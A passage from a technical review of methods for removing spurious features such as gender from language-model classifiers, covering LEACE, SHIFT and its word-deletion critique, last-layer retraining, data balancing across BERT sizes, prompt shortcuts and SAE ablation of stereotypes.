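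Data in which gender and profession are merely correlated cause a milder version of this. Take again the simple model of two noisy numbers, averaging ±p for profession and ±g for gender. Suppose one fits LEACE on data in which a share *q* of people fit the stereotype, and write ρ = 2q − 1. LEACE then removes some of the profession signal along with gender, and a classifier trained on the ambiguous set afterwards has these accuracies on people who fit the stereotype (*a*) and those who don't (*b*):

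a = Φ( pg(1 − ρ) / √(g² + ρ²p²) )

b = Φ( pg(1 + ρ) / √(g² + ρ²p²) )

With p = 1.645 and g = 2, the values that resembled the original Gemma-2-2B classifier, this gives, in per cent:

| Share of the erasure data that fits the stereotype | a | b | P | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 50.0 |
| 75 | 77.7 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 39.4 |
| 95 | 55.3 | 99.4 | 77.3 | 27.9 |
| 100 | Nothing to learn from | | | |

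The G values below 50 show over-correction, which one can avoid only if gender and profession are nearly independent in the text used for erasure. That text doesn't need profession labels, but if it has them, one could train the classifier on it instead, which is how the oracle works.

For erasure at different model sizes, there is some evidence from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, look for SAE features that are more active on images CLIP itself recognises as, say, "male", and whose direction resembles CLIP's vector for that word. They compute a set of perpendicular unit vectors *Q* that spans the selected directions, and subtract the part of the image's vector *e* that lies in that space:

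e′ = e − λ QQᵀe

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove, and *e* is the SAE's reconstruction of the image's vector. The method applies this only to images it flags as probably affected. For recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rises from 78.9 to 83.5 per cent with the smaller of two image encoders and from 73.4 to 85.2 per cent with the larger.

The gain is more than twice as large for the larger encoder, mainly because that encoder scores lower before erasure. After erasure, the larger encoder is only 1.8 points ahead. The encoders also divide images into patches of different sizes, so they differ in more than model size. The method doesn't rely on gender labels from the dataset, because CLIP learned what "male" means from a much broader collection of images and captions.

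### Deleting the gendered words

One can also leave the model alone and edit the biographies. A 2025 critique of the biography test argues that the task is too easy to validate SHIFT, since features that only detect particular words would be enough to solve it. The critics support this with experiments on Pythia-70M:

| Method | P | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating all 55 features that SHIFT selected | 88.5 | 76.0 |
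| Ablating only the 10 directly after the embeddings | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Ablating only the other 45 | 84 | 58.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining, probe on layer 4 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Deleting gendered words, probe on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Deleting gendered words, probe on layer 4 | 86.5 | Not reported |

Features directly after the embeddings can respond only to single tokens, because the model has not yet combined any words. Ablating ten of these features improves accuracy more than ablating the 45 from all the later positions. Karvonen and colleagues had found a similar pattern. In their work, accuracy rose from 59 per cent to 86 per cent with only the embedding features ablated, to 84 per cent with only the later ones ablated, and to 88 per cent with both.

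Gender can also be removed later in the model. Using SAEs like those in the original experiment, Karvonen and colleagues reached 79 per cent by ablating features only in the residual stream of layers 3 and 4. They reached 90 per cent with a single SAE at layer 4, of a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features active. The weaker results in later layers may therefore be due more to the older SAEs than to where the model represents gender.

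In the word-deletion experiment, the critics removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a probe on the ambiguous set. The probe uses no SAE, and at layer 1 it is as accurate as retrained SHIFT. They also found that a language model is hardly needed, since a probe on another model's averaged embeddings did well after the same deletions.

The match depends on the layer, however. At layer 4, where SHIFT's probe reads the activations, word deletion scores 6.6 points lower than retrained SHIFT. The critics don't explain how they chose layer 1. If they chose it by comparing layers on the balanced set, part of the 93.7 comes from that choice. The deletion list also omits first names and words such as "mother", and later layers may express their gender information more clearly. Gender accuracy at both layers would show whether that explains the drop,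 but the critique doesn't report it.

Word deletion also requires knowing the spurious feature in advance, which SHIFT in principle does not:

| Method | What a person provides | Must the person know the spurious feature? | Needs an SAE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck probing | Keywords for the task | No | No |
| Sparse probing with irrelevant features zeroed | Judgements of features | No | Yes |
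| Nullspace projection, LEACE | Gender labels on text where gender and profession vary separately | Yes | No |
| Word deletion | A list of gendered words | Yes | No |
| SHIFT, CircuitLasso | Judgements of dozens of features | No | Yes |

One reply to the critique points out this advantage of SHIFT, and distinguishes between whether a method works as intended and whether it beats simpler ones. SHIFT did work as intended, since its ablations removed enough gender information that retraining didn't bring the bias back. But the critics' results undermine the claim that it beats simpler methods. The reply also raises a more serious possibility, that SHIFT succeeds on the biographies only because it amounts to deleting words. If so, it might fail on the same tasks where word deletion fails.

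### What the biographies can show about larger models

The critics conclude only that this dataset, or any equally simple one, is a poor way to judge SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Their feature ablations and word-deletion experiments use only Pythia-70M, apart from the word-deletion run on another model's embeddings. They expect the criticism to apply to Gemma-2-2B too, because the problem is in the data, but they report no test of this.

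Word deletion can reasonably be expected to work about as well on larger models, since the biographies contain the same pronouns whichever model is used. But a larger model might infer more about gender from what remains after the deletions, such as names or the mention of a women's college, which would make word deletion less effective. SHIFT's results on Gemma-2-2B don't settle whether word deletion would be enough. SHIFT reached 95.0 per cent there after retraining, without access to embedding features, but features in later layers can also be simple word detectors. Running word deletion on both Gemma models would take little work, because it requires only a list of words and a probe.

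If single words carry most of the gender information, the biographies are also a limited test of how debiasing changes with size. The word "she" is easy to detect in a model of any size. Most of what a larger model adds is in its later layers, where it can represent things that no single word expresses. A method that removed only word detectors could score close to the oracle on all three models, but those scores would not measure how well it handles more abstract spurious features.

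How the original classifier is trained also strongly affects how biased it is. Karvonen and colleagues also trained probes on male professors and female nurses. Their Pythia-70M probe relied mostly on gender (P 72 per cent, G 77 per cent), while their Gemma-2-2B probe relied mostly on profession (P 86 per cent, G 64 per cent). These figures imply that the Gemma probe was right about 72 per cent of male nurses and female professors, twice the 36 per cent implied for Marks and colleagues' original classifier on the same model.

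The layer may explain some of this difference, but training settings also matter. Karvonen and colleagues found that a Gemma-2-2B probe hardly learned gender when trained with a large batch size (the number of examples per training step), with a G below 55 per cent. They reduced the batch size so that the probe would learn more about both profession and gender. They also reversed the task for this model, ablating profession features to make the probe better at gender, because it had too little gender bias to remove. So the smaller model isn't always more biased by the same amount, and changing the batch size can make a method's possible gain much larger or smaller.

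### Building a harder test

A harder test needs a spurious feature that can still be predicted after the most obvious words are deleted. One way to check is to delete those words and train two probes to predict the feature, one on the averaged embeddings and one on a later layer. If the embedding probe barely beats chance and the later-layer probe is accurate, the model must be computing the feature from combinations of words. The later-layer probe should be very accurate, because weak traces of a feature do little harm, as the simple model of retraining showed.

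The test also has to suit every model in the comparison. Karvonen and colleagues built a second task from Amazon reviews, with sentiment and product category as the two features and pairs of categories such as books and CDs, or software and electronics. Sentiment is harder to delete than gender, since a sentence like "I sent it back after a week" is negative without any obviously negative word. Deleting words such as "great" and "terrible" would still remove some of the sentiment.

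They report that their main findings hold on this task for Gemma-2-2B. They left out Pythia-70M because probes on it were poor at recognising product categories, so a comparison across sizes would have to start with a larger model. The reply to the critique suggests that these reviews could be used to compare SHIFT with word deletion.

Karvonen and colleagues also replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes it practical to test many pairs of features. Its ratings agreed only moderately with human labels, scoring 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also had to ablate more features in larger models before differences between SAEs became visible, so ablating a fixed number of features could put larger models at a disadvantage.

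Another way to find suitable features is to label texts by concept, as *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) did. GPT-3.5 labeled each text with any concepts that applied from a fixed list, and the researchers kept only the labels it gave in two separate runs. A review can be about poor service without using the word "service", so no short list of words captures such a concept completely. One could select reviews in which the concept always coincides with the label, and use the rest to build a balanced test set. Errors in the concept labels would affect the test scores, so people would need to check a sample of them.

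The critics acknowledge that later work has had promising results on more complex datasets, but they still consider those datasets fairly artificial. They would rather see SHIFT improve a probe that detects deception, which has to rely on something the model computes and not on particular words. They would count success there as conclusive evidence that the method is useful.

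## Retraining on balanced data as models grow

SHIFT and CircuitLasso work without any counterexamples, such as male nurses, in the training data. A developer who has a few hundred counterexamples can use simpler methods, which retrain all or part of a classifier on better-balanced data. Most of the evidence on how these methods behave as language models grow is now dated, since it comes from BERT and similar models of 2018 and 2019, all with fewer than 400 million parameters.

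### Refitting only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting assumes that a classifier trained on biased data has usually learned the intended feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background (land or water) is a spurious cue for the kind of bird. A network they trained on images where the background always matched the bird scored 38.4 per cent on its worst group, but 94 per cent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had evidently learned to recognise the birds without seeing a counterexample.

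The assumption can fail. In another experiment, each image combined an easy spurious feature (a handwritten 0 or 1) with a much harder intended one (a photograph of a car or a truck). When the two features were perfectly correlated in training, refitting the last layer didn't recover the intended feature with high accuracy.

The method has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the full training set in the ordinary way, without group labels.
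2. Take a smaller set of new examples with group labels. Keep all of the smallest group and draw equally many examples from each of the others.
3. Run these examples through the network and record the input to its last layer.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a logistic regression on the recorded values, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten random draws and average the weights.

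The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues choose it on half of the group-labelled data, then refit on all of it. They fine-tuned one BERT model on each of the two text datasets described earlier, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The scores are in per cent:

| Method | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
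|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |
| Group DRO | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |

Group DRO, which trains for the worst group, needs a group label for every training example. Deep feature reweighting needs group labels only for the smaller set, and does about as well on CivilComments and three points worse on MultiNLI. It lowers average accuracy by five points on CivilComments, where most comments are harmless and the original classifier does well by rarely calling anything toxic.

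Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether the benefit comes from refitting the last layer or from the balance of the new data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the refit, with the amount of data held constant. Refitting tended to help only when the new data were better balanced than the old, and it hurt when they were worse balanced. On CivilComments, the refitted classifier scored about the same on its worst group as a network trained from the start at the same ratio.

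Equal groups are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, and Hill and colleagues cite work showing that the best mix for this dataset has more majority than minority examples. They also found little sign that training runs of ordinary length squeeze the features of each class together, although they had first suspected that refitting helps because new data undo this squeezing.

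A variant called automatic feature reweighting doesn't need group labels for the refit. It gives each new example a weight proportional to

β exp(−γ p)

where *p* is the probability that the original classifier assigns to the correct label, γ sets how strongly the weights favour mistakes, and β corrects for the size of the class. With γ = 4, an example to which the classifier gives 5 per cent counts about 37 times as much as one in the same class to which it gives 95 per cent. Since a biased classifier is most often wrong about the exceptions, this roughly balances the groups.

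### Balancing classes instead of groups

Group labels are expensive, but every training set has class labels. LaBonte and colleagues compare three ways to give each class equal influence. Subsetting removes random examples from the larger classes once, before training. Upsampling keeps all the data but picks a class at random, with equal probability, and then draws an example from it. Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes. On average, upsampling and upweighting optimise the same loss.

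Group-balancing applies the same operations to groups. The group counts given earlier for CivilComments show how far apart the two are when one removes data:

| Group | Original | Classes balanced | Groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic, no identity mentioned | 148,186 (55%) | 18,958 (31%) | 12,731 (25%) |
| Not toxic, identity mentioned | 90,337 (34%) | 11,557 (19%) | 12,731 (25%) |
| Toxic, no identity mentioned | 12,731 (5%) | 12,731 (21%) | 12,731 (25%) |
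| Toxic, identity mentioned | 17,784 (7%) | 17,784 (29%) | 12,731 (25%) |

Balancing the classes in CivilComments brings the groups much closer to equal size but leaves the spurious correlation in place. The odds that a comment is toxic are 2.3 times as high if it mentions an identity, both before and after class-balancing. Only group-balancing brings that ratio to 1. So when class-balancing raises worst-group accuracy, much of the improvement probably comes from correcting the classifier's tendency to label everything harmless rather than from weakening its reliance on identity terms.

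MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so class-balancing changes nothing. Balancing its groups by removing examples would leave 9,126 of its 206,175 training examples. Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 68.9 per cent for a network trained only on such a subset. That is 5.8 points below deep feature reweighting, which learns its features from all the data and uses balanced data only to retrain the last layer. Class-balancing does not help with the ambiguous biographies either, because each class contains a single group.

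The choice between the three methods can matter a lot. On CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues found that upsampling and upweighting helped BERT-Base's worst group at first, but the benefit collapsed as training went on. They believe the network overfits the small groups within the smaller class. This is plausible because, if each pass draws as many comments as the training set contains, upsampling shows the network each toxic comment about 88 times over 20 passes, compared with about 11 times for each harmless one.

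Subsetting avoids this repetition but discards most of the harmless comments. LaBonte and colleagues therefore propose a mixture, which removes data from the larger class until the ratio is, say, three to one, then upsamples the smaller class until the two are balanced. At that ratio, the mixture reached 77.6 per cent accuracy on CivilComments' worst group, better than any of the three methods alone. Subsetting can also backfire if the larger class contains a rare group. Waterbirds has only 184 training images of land birds on water, and subsetting leaves about 56 of them.

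A developer who has fine-tuned a network with a poor balancing method may not have to start again. Hill and colleagues found that refitting the last layer on new class-balanced data could restore worst-group accuracy to the level of the best class-balanced training. They argue that a linear refit on fixed features avoids the instability of training the whole network for a long time.

### Five sizes of BERT

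LaBonte and colleagues also varied the size of the model. For text, they fine-tuned five pretrained versions of BERT on CivilComments and MultiNLI:

| Version | Layers | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2 | 128 | 4.4 million |
| Mini | 4 | 256 | 11.2 million |
| Small | 4 | 512 | 28.8 million |
| Medium | 8 | 512 | 41.4 million |
| Base | 12 | 768 | 109 million |

Pythia-70M would fall between the last two. LaBonte and colleagues trained each version for 20 passes over the data, with three random seeds. They used no early stopping so that any harm from overfitting would show.

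On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy improved with model size only when the classes were suitably balanced. With no balancing, or an unsuitable method, it stayed flat or fell as models grew, and these declines were larger than on the other datasets. Even with suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy dropped slightly once models were large enough to fit the training data perfectly. On MultiNLI, none of the five model versions fitted the training data perfectly, and worst-group accuracy was much higher for the larger ones.

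The image results are more favourable. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of the image network ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters. With suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on CelebA (recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities) kept rising well past the size at which the networks fitted the training data perfectly. The researchers don't know why the results on CivilComments differ.

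Their main figures combine image and text results. Worst-group accuracy improved with model size by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted the training data perfectly, and by up to 40 points among models that didn't. They don't state which datasets produced these maximum gains, and they report the accuracy at each size only in graphs, so neither figure can be treated as a result for language models.

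Bigger models may also have much higher worst-group accuracy than the smallest model without relying less on the spurious feature. A two-layer BERT is poor at judging whether one sentence follows from another, with or without a negation. Average accuracy rose with size on every dataset, whatever the balancing, so some of the improvement on the worst group must come from general competence. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy at each size would be a better measure of reliance.

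### Why earlier studies disagreed

Before this, two studies had reached apparently opposite conclusions about size. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that larger models did worse on rare groups. They worked only with images and weighted the loss on each example by

1 / (its group's share of the training data)

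so that every group counted equally. On CelebA they varied the width of a ten-layer network. The narrowest scored 74.4 per cent on its worst group, while networks wide enough to fit the training data perfectly scored below 40. On Waterbirds they trained a logistic regression on random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. It did best with 90 combinations (73.4 per cent) and reached at most 57.6 per cent once it could fit the training data perfectly.

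Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorisation. Suppose a training set of 10,000 examples has 100 exceptions to the spurious rule, and the intended feature is noisy enough to give the wrong answer for 5 per cent of examples. A large model can fit everything by following the spurious feature and memorising 100 exceptions, or by following the intended feature and memorising 500 examples. They prove for a linear classifier that training favours the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising more examples takes larger weights, so training leads to the spurious rule. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, and the weighted loss penalises errors on them heavily, so the model has to use the intended feature.

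The group weights stop mattering in the large model because they multiply a loss that is close to zero on every example. Removing data does matter, because with 100 exceptions and 100 other examples, a model that uses the spurious rule must still memorise 100 examples, while one that uses the intended rule must memorise only 10. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups by removing data, larger models did better on the worst group instead of worse. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4 per cent of the data scored 84.9 per cent, about ten points more than the best small network trained on all the data with group weights.

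In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained models with the unweighted average loss. They fine-tuned pretrained BERT models of different depths and widths on MultiNLI, and larger ones did better on the worst group. When they trained the same architectures from random weights, size made almost no difference. On images, larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and about the same on CelebA.

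The studies differ in several ways:

| | Sagawa and colleagues | Pham and colleagues | LaBonte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text data | None | MultiNLI | CivilComments, MultiNLI |
| Pretraining | Fixed pretrained features on Waterbirds | With and without | Always |
| Balancing | Groups, by weights or removal | None | None, or classes by three methods |
| Larger models on the worst group | Worse with weights, better with removal | Better or unchanged | Better with suitable balancing, otherwise flat or worse |

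The loss explains more of the disagreement than pretraining does. When Pham and colleagues repeated both of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with the plain loss, without group weights, the harm from size disappeared. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that plain training gives poor worst-group accuracy at every size, so in their experiments small models gained from the group weights and large ones lost that gain. Pretraining can't fully explain the disagreement, because Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds classifier used pretrained features and still got worse as it grew. Pretraining seems to determine whether larger models improve on the worst group or merely stay level.

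Pham and colleagues advise developers without group labels to use larger pretrained models. But their only text dataset has balanced classes, and LaBonte and colleagues found that a larger model alone did not help on CivilComments, where the classes are imbalanced. The collapse of upsampling and upweighting on CivilComments also resembles what Sagawa and colleagues saw. In both cases, a network with enough capacity or training can memorise the rare examples that the weighting was meant to help it learn from.

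### What pretraining adds

Pretraining helps mainly by letting a model learn more from the few exceptions in its training data, as the removal experiment by Tu and colleagues showed. They also compared two sizes of BERT with two sizes of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but learned from ten times as much text. None of the training was balanced. HANS is the test set described earlier, PAWS is a similar one for paraphrases, and the scores are in per cent:

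| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | 67.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

Going from BERT-base to BERT-large adds 1.7 points on ordinary sentence pairs and 8.9 on HANS, so on this task size helps most where the spurious cue fails. But pretraining text matters at least as much. RoBERTa-base beats BERT-base, which is the same size, by 11.6 points on HANS, and it also beats the much larger BERT-large. The models in the biography experiments also differ in both size and pretraining text. Gemma-2-9B is larger than Pythia-70M and was pretrained on about 27 times as many tokens.

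Neither size nor more text helps consistently on PAWS. The differences are also small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 4.8 points for RoBERTa-large). The exceptions in the paraphrase task are harder to learn. Tu and colleagues found that training on related datasets at the same time improved accuracy on the difficult pairs, again by helping the model generalise from the exceptions it had. This is an option for developers who can't collect more exceptions.

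### The level after retraining and the gain from it

These studies mostly measure how accurate a model of a given size is after training, with or without balancing. How much balancing adds at that size is a different quantity:

gain at size N = accuracy with balancing at N − accuracy without balancing at N

A model retrained on balanced data can improve with size while the gain from balancing shrinks, if the model trained on unbalanced data improves faster. BERT's improvement with size on MultiNLI doesn't measure this gain, because the classes in LaBonte and colleagues' data were already balanced. It shows only that larger models require less correction.

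Where the studies allow a comparison, the effect of model size on the gain from balancing varies. On CivilComments, suitable class-balancing turned a flat or falling trend into a mostly rising one, so its gain grew over much of the size range. LaBonte and colleagues also repeated Pham and colleagues' experiments with ResNets, an older family of image networks. There, class-balancing made the trend with size much steeper on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised accuracy by a large and roughly constant amount, leaving the trend unchanged. The gain from Sagawa and colleagues' group weights shrank as models grew.

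Neither Kirichenko and colleagues nor Hill and colleagues report a trend with model size for last-layer retraining on text. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study of last-layer retraining or group-balancing on several sizes of decoder models, which predict the next token (Pythia and Gemma are examples), though one may well exist. The nearest result is in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), which covers Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters but compares three fine-tuning methods, none of which rebalances data. On one instruction-following task with a spurious ratio of 90 per cent, accuracy fell slightly with size under supervised fine-tuning (33.8, 33.4 and 31.4 per cent) but rose slightly under direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers (35.8, 37.2 and 38.2 per cent).

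The biography experiments provide this missing kind of comparison, although neither team presents them that way. They keep the language model fixed, so fitting a new probe on balanced biographies amounts to last-layer retraining. The resulting classifier is the oracle. In Yin and colleagues' results, the oracle's accuracy rises with each step up in model size, but its lead over the original classifier, which is the gain from retraining, falls from 31.1 points on Pythia-70M to 25.5 on Gemma-2-2B and 24.9 on Gemma-2-9B. The second drop is only 0.6 points, and part of the first may come from the choice of layer.

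## Spurious features in prompted models, text generation and reward models

Most people use a language model by writing a prompt and reading the answer, not by fitting a probe to its activations. Developers also fine-tune whole models or train them with a reward model, which scores answers. Spurious features can affect all of these uses, and some of the research on them covers larger models than the biography experiments did. But these studies rarely test one method at several model sizes, and a good result on one large model shows only that the method works on that model.

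### Shortcuts in the prompt

A model can learn to label new texts from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted spurious features in prompts containing four labelled texts, such as film reviews. Every text with one of the labels ended in the same trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." The researchers then added the trigger to new texts with the other label.

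A model that follows the trigger will mislabel these texts, so the drop in accuracy from ordinary prompts and texts measures how much the model relies on the shortcut. The drop depends on the trigger being in both the prompt and the new text. The trigger almost never changed accuracy by more than five points when it was only in the prompt, and changed it by less than four when it was only in the new text.

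The models were GPT-2 in two sizes and OPT, a family that Meta released in 2022, in four. These are OPT's averages over three datasets of reviews and one of offensive posts, in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Drop, word trigger | Accuracy left | Drop, sentence trigger | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1 | 8.8 | 75.3 | 29.6 | 54.5 |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7 | 5.4 | 77.3 | 30.9 | 51.9 |
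| OPT-6.7B | 86.8 | 9.4 | 77.4 | 29.5 | 57.3 |
| OPT-13B | 90.0 | 18.9 | 71.1 | 32.9 | 57.1 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. With the word trigger, the evidence for this comes mostly from the 13B model, the only one that clearly stands out. With the sentence trigger, accuracy drops only 3.3 points more at 13B than at 1.3B, and the 13B model is more accurate both before and after the drop.

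The two GPT-2 models differ much more. The average drop with the word trigger was 1.0 point for the small model and 33.7 points for the large one. But the small model labelled reviews with close to chance accuracy even with ordinary prompts, so it had not learned the task, and in most cases it had not learned the trigger either.

A second task was to extract a piece of information, such as a film director's name, from a question. The trigger was a pair of marks placed around the answer in the prompt but around something else in the test. Tang and colleagues report the same trend with size, but in their figures for OPT the average drop mostly shrank as the models grew. It was 9.2 points at 1.3B, 8.5 at 2.7B, 4.4 at 6.7B and 5.5 at 13B.

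The classification test was not balanced, because the trigger always suggested the wrong label. On a balanced set, only a quarter of the texts would contain a misleading trigger, and the drops would be smaller. The experiments include no method for removing the reliance on the trigger, but such a method would restore at most about as much accuracy as the trigger took away. For OPT, that limit doubles from the smallest model to the largest with the word trigger but hardly changes with the sentence trigger.

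Choosing better examples did not help. In prompts with eight examples, a trigger in only one of them caused a large drop. Using more examples made the drop smaller, but none of the prompts included a counterexample, in which the trigger appears with the other label.

The GPT-2 and OPT models tested are old and fairly small, and neither family was trained to follow instructions. The newer Llama results in the previous section, which concern fine-tuning on biased data, show no consistent trend with model size. The finding that larger models follow shortcuts more is therefore best read as a result about GPT-2 and OPT.

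### Ablating features while a model writes

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* tests whether ablation can remove stereotypes from a model's answers without damaging related knowledge. The researchers gave an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or professions and asked it to write a label after each. For names, the label was a race or a gender, and the dataset records the right answer. The 400 names are balanced, with 50 for each combination of four races and two genders.

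For the 41 professions, the label was a race, a gender or a level of education. A janitor has no correct race, so the researchers measured how far the model's answers departed from a reference distribution:

KL = Σ P(c) log( P(c) / R(c) )

Here P(c) is the share of answers that give label *c* for a profession, and R(c) is the reference share. The reference shares are equal across labels for race and gender, and come from US labour statistics for education. The score is zero if the two distributions match. The published values imply base-2 logarithms, so the score is 1 for gender if the model always gives a profession the same gender, and 2 for race if it always gives the same race.

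They zeroed 100 SAE features in each layer, at the last token of each name or profession, and compared two ways of choosing them. Attribution uses integrated gradients, as SHIFT does, to estimate how much each feature changes the probability of the label. Correlation selects the features whose activation varies most closely with the label. The table shows the results when they chose the features on names (for race and gender) or on professions (for education):

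| Bias in professions | Features chosen by | Names recognised, before and after (%) | KL, before and after | Change in KL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Attribution | 94.9 → 92.9 | 0.910 → 0.599 | −34.2 |
| Race | Correlation | 94.9 → 95.2 | 0.910 → 1.125 | +23.6 |
| Gender | Attribution | 87.3 → 88.0 | 0.686 → 0.644 | −6.1 |
| Gender | Correlation | 87.3 → 87.5 | 0.686 → 0.656 | −4.4 |
| Education | Attribution | | 1.692 → 2.969 | +75.5 |
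| Education | Correlation | | 1.692 → 1.172 | −30.7 |

Ablating the features chosen by attribution reduced race bias far more than gender bias, and it badly damaged the model's answers about education. Before ablation, 75 per cent of the answers for teachers were "Bachelor" and 25 per cent were "Master". Afterwards, all were "Bachelor". The researchers call this prior collapse, because the model falls back on a common answer whatever the profession. Professions differ in the education they require, so the ablated features probably carried information the task needs, as some did in the Gemma classifiers.

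The KL score has a weakness that the biography test avoids. A model that assigned races to professions at random would score close to zero, even though it had lost an ability rather than a stereotype. The name task only partly guards against this. Ablation also affected the quality of the output, which the researchers measured by perplexity (how improbable the text is under another language model, GPT-2 Large). Ablating the race features in the table raised perplexity by 3.4 per cent, but ablating gender features chosen by attribution on professions raised it by 70.5 per cent.

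The benefit also depends on the prompt's layout. When the researchers asked for the label before the name or profession instead of after it, every ablation of race features made the model worse at recognising names and increased its race bias.

Winogender, a more natural test, has 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun's gender conflicts with the majority gender of the occupation. Ablating gender features chosen by attribution raised accuracy on these from 69.6 to 79.6 per cent. If the set has equal numbers of male, female and neutral pronouns, the published averages imply that accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype fell only from about 87 to 85 per cent. The gap between the two kinds of sentence would then have shrunk from about 17 points to 5, on a test balanced in the same way as the biographies. Choosing features by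 correlation worked almost as well, with 78.6 per cent accuracy on the conflicting sentences.

The researchers repeated the profession experiments on Gemma-2-2B. They report these results as percentage changes, but their table of starting values makes it possible to work out the absolute reductions as well:

| Ablation by attribution | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias before (KL) | 0.115 | 0.686 |
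| Reduction, features chosen on names | 24.0% (0.028) | 6.1% (0.042) |
| Reduction, features chosen on professions | 23.6% (0.027) | 3.5% (0.024) |
| Race bias before (KL) | 0.55 | 0.910 |
| Reduction, over both choices of features | 2.5–3.9% (0.014–0.021) | 23.1–34.2% (0.210–0.311) |

For gender, the percentage reduction is much smaller in the larger model, but the absolute reduction is about the same because the larger model starts with six times as much bias. For race, both reductions are greater in the larger model. The smaller model recognises the race associated with a name only 61.8 per cent of the time, which the researchers warn makes its results hard to interpret. Its lower starting bias may partly reflect inconsistent answers, which bring the shares closer to equal.

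They could not extend the ablations to Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, because attribution scores from the available sparse autoencoders were zero or too low to use. Without ablation, gender bias was almost the same in the two models (0.761 and 0.768).

### Why zeroing can increase a bias

Some components push a model towards a stereotype and others push it away. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, encountered this when they zeroed neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, a model with strong training in Spanish. They gave each model pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "Christian" and "Muslim" in a sentence about a job applicant, and scored every neuron by

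score = average over pairs of | μ₁ − μ₂ |

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's mean activations on the two prompts. The absolute value discards the direction of the difference. Suppose one neuron adds 3 points to the stereotyped answer and another subtracts 2. Both score highly. Zeroing both reduces the bias by 1 point, but zeroing only the second increases it by 2.

Zeroing between 1 and 40 neurons moved bias in both directions, and the effect could reverse as more neurons were zeroed. It did little damage to general performance; the 1B model's scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge averaged 99.5 per cent of their original level. Martra and colleagues propose scoring neurons by the sign of their response as well as its size.

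*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* also ranks features by the absolute value of their attribution or correlation. Its ablations may therefore have removed some features that reduced stereotyping, which could help explain why several ablations increased bias. Ranking features by signed attribution towards the stereotyped label would test this.

The two Llama models allow a cleaner comparison of sizes than models from different families. Martra and colleagues measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions, some of which don't contain enough information to identify the person they ask about. The bias score is positive for stereotyped answers and negative for the opposite, though BBQ isn't balanced in the sense used for the biographies. On the questions without enough information, the score before any intervention was 1.70 per cent for the 1B model and 4.12 per cent for the 3B model.

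The neurons were also more spread out across layers in the larger model. Of the 200 highest-scoring neurons for each attribute, the last layer contained 54 to 80 per cent in the 1B model and 37.5 to 69 per cent in the 3B model. Zeroing 20 neurons in each model may therefore remove a smaller share of the relevant signal from the larger one, so a weaker effect there would not show that its bias is harder to remove.

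### Preventing reliance during fine-tuning

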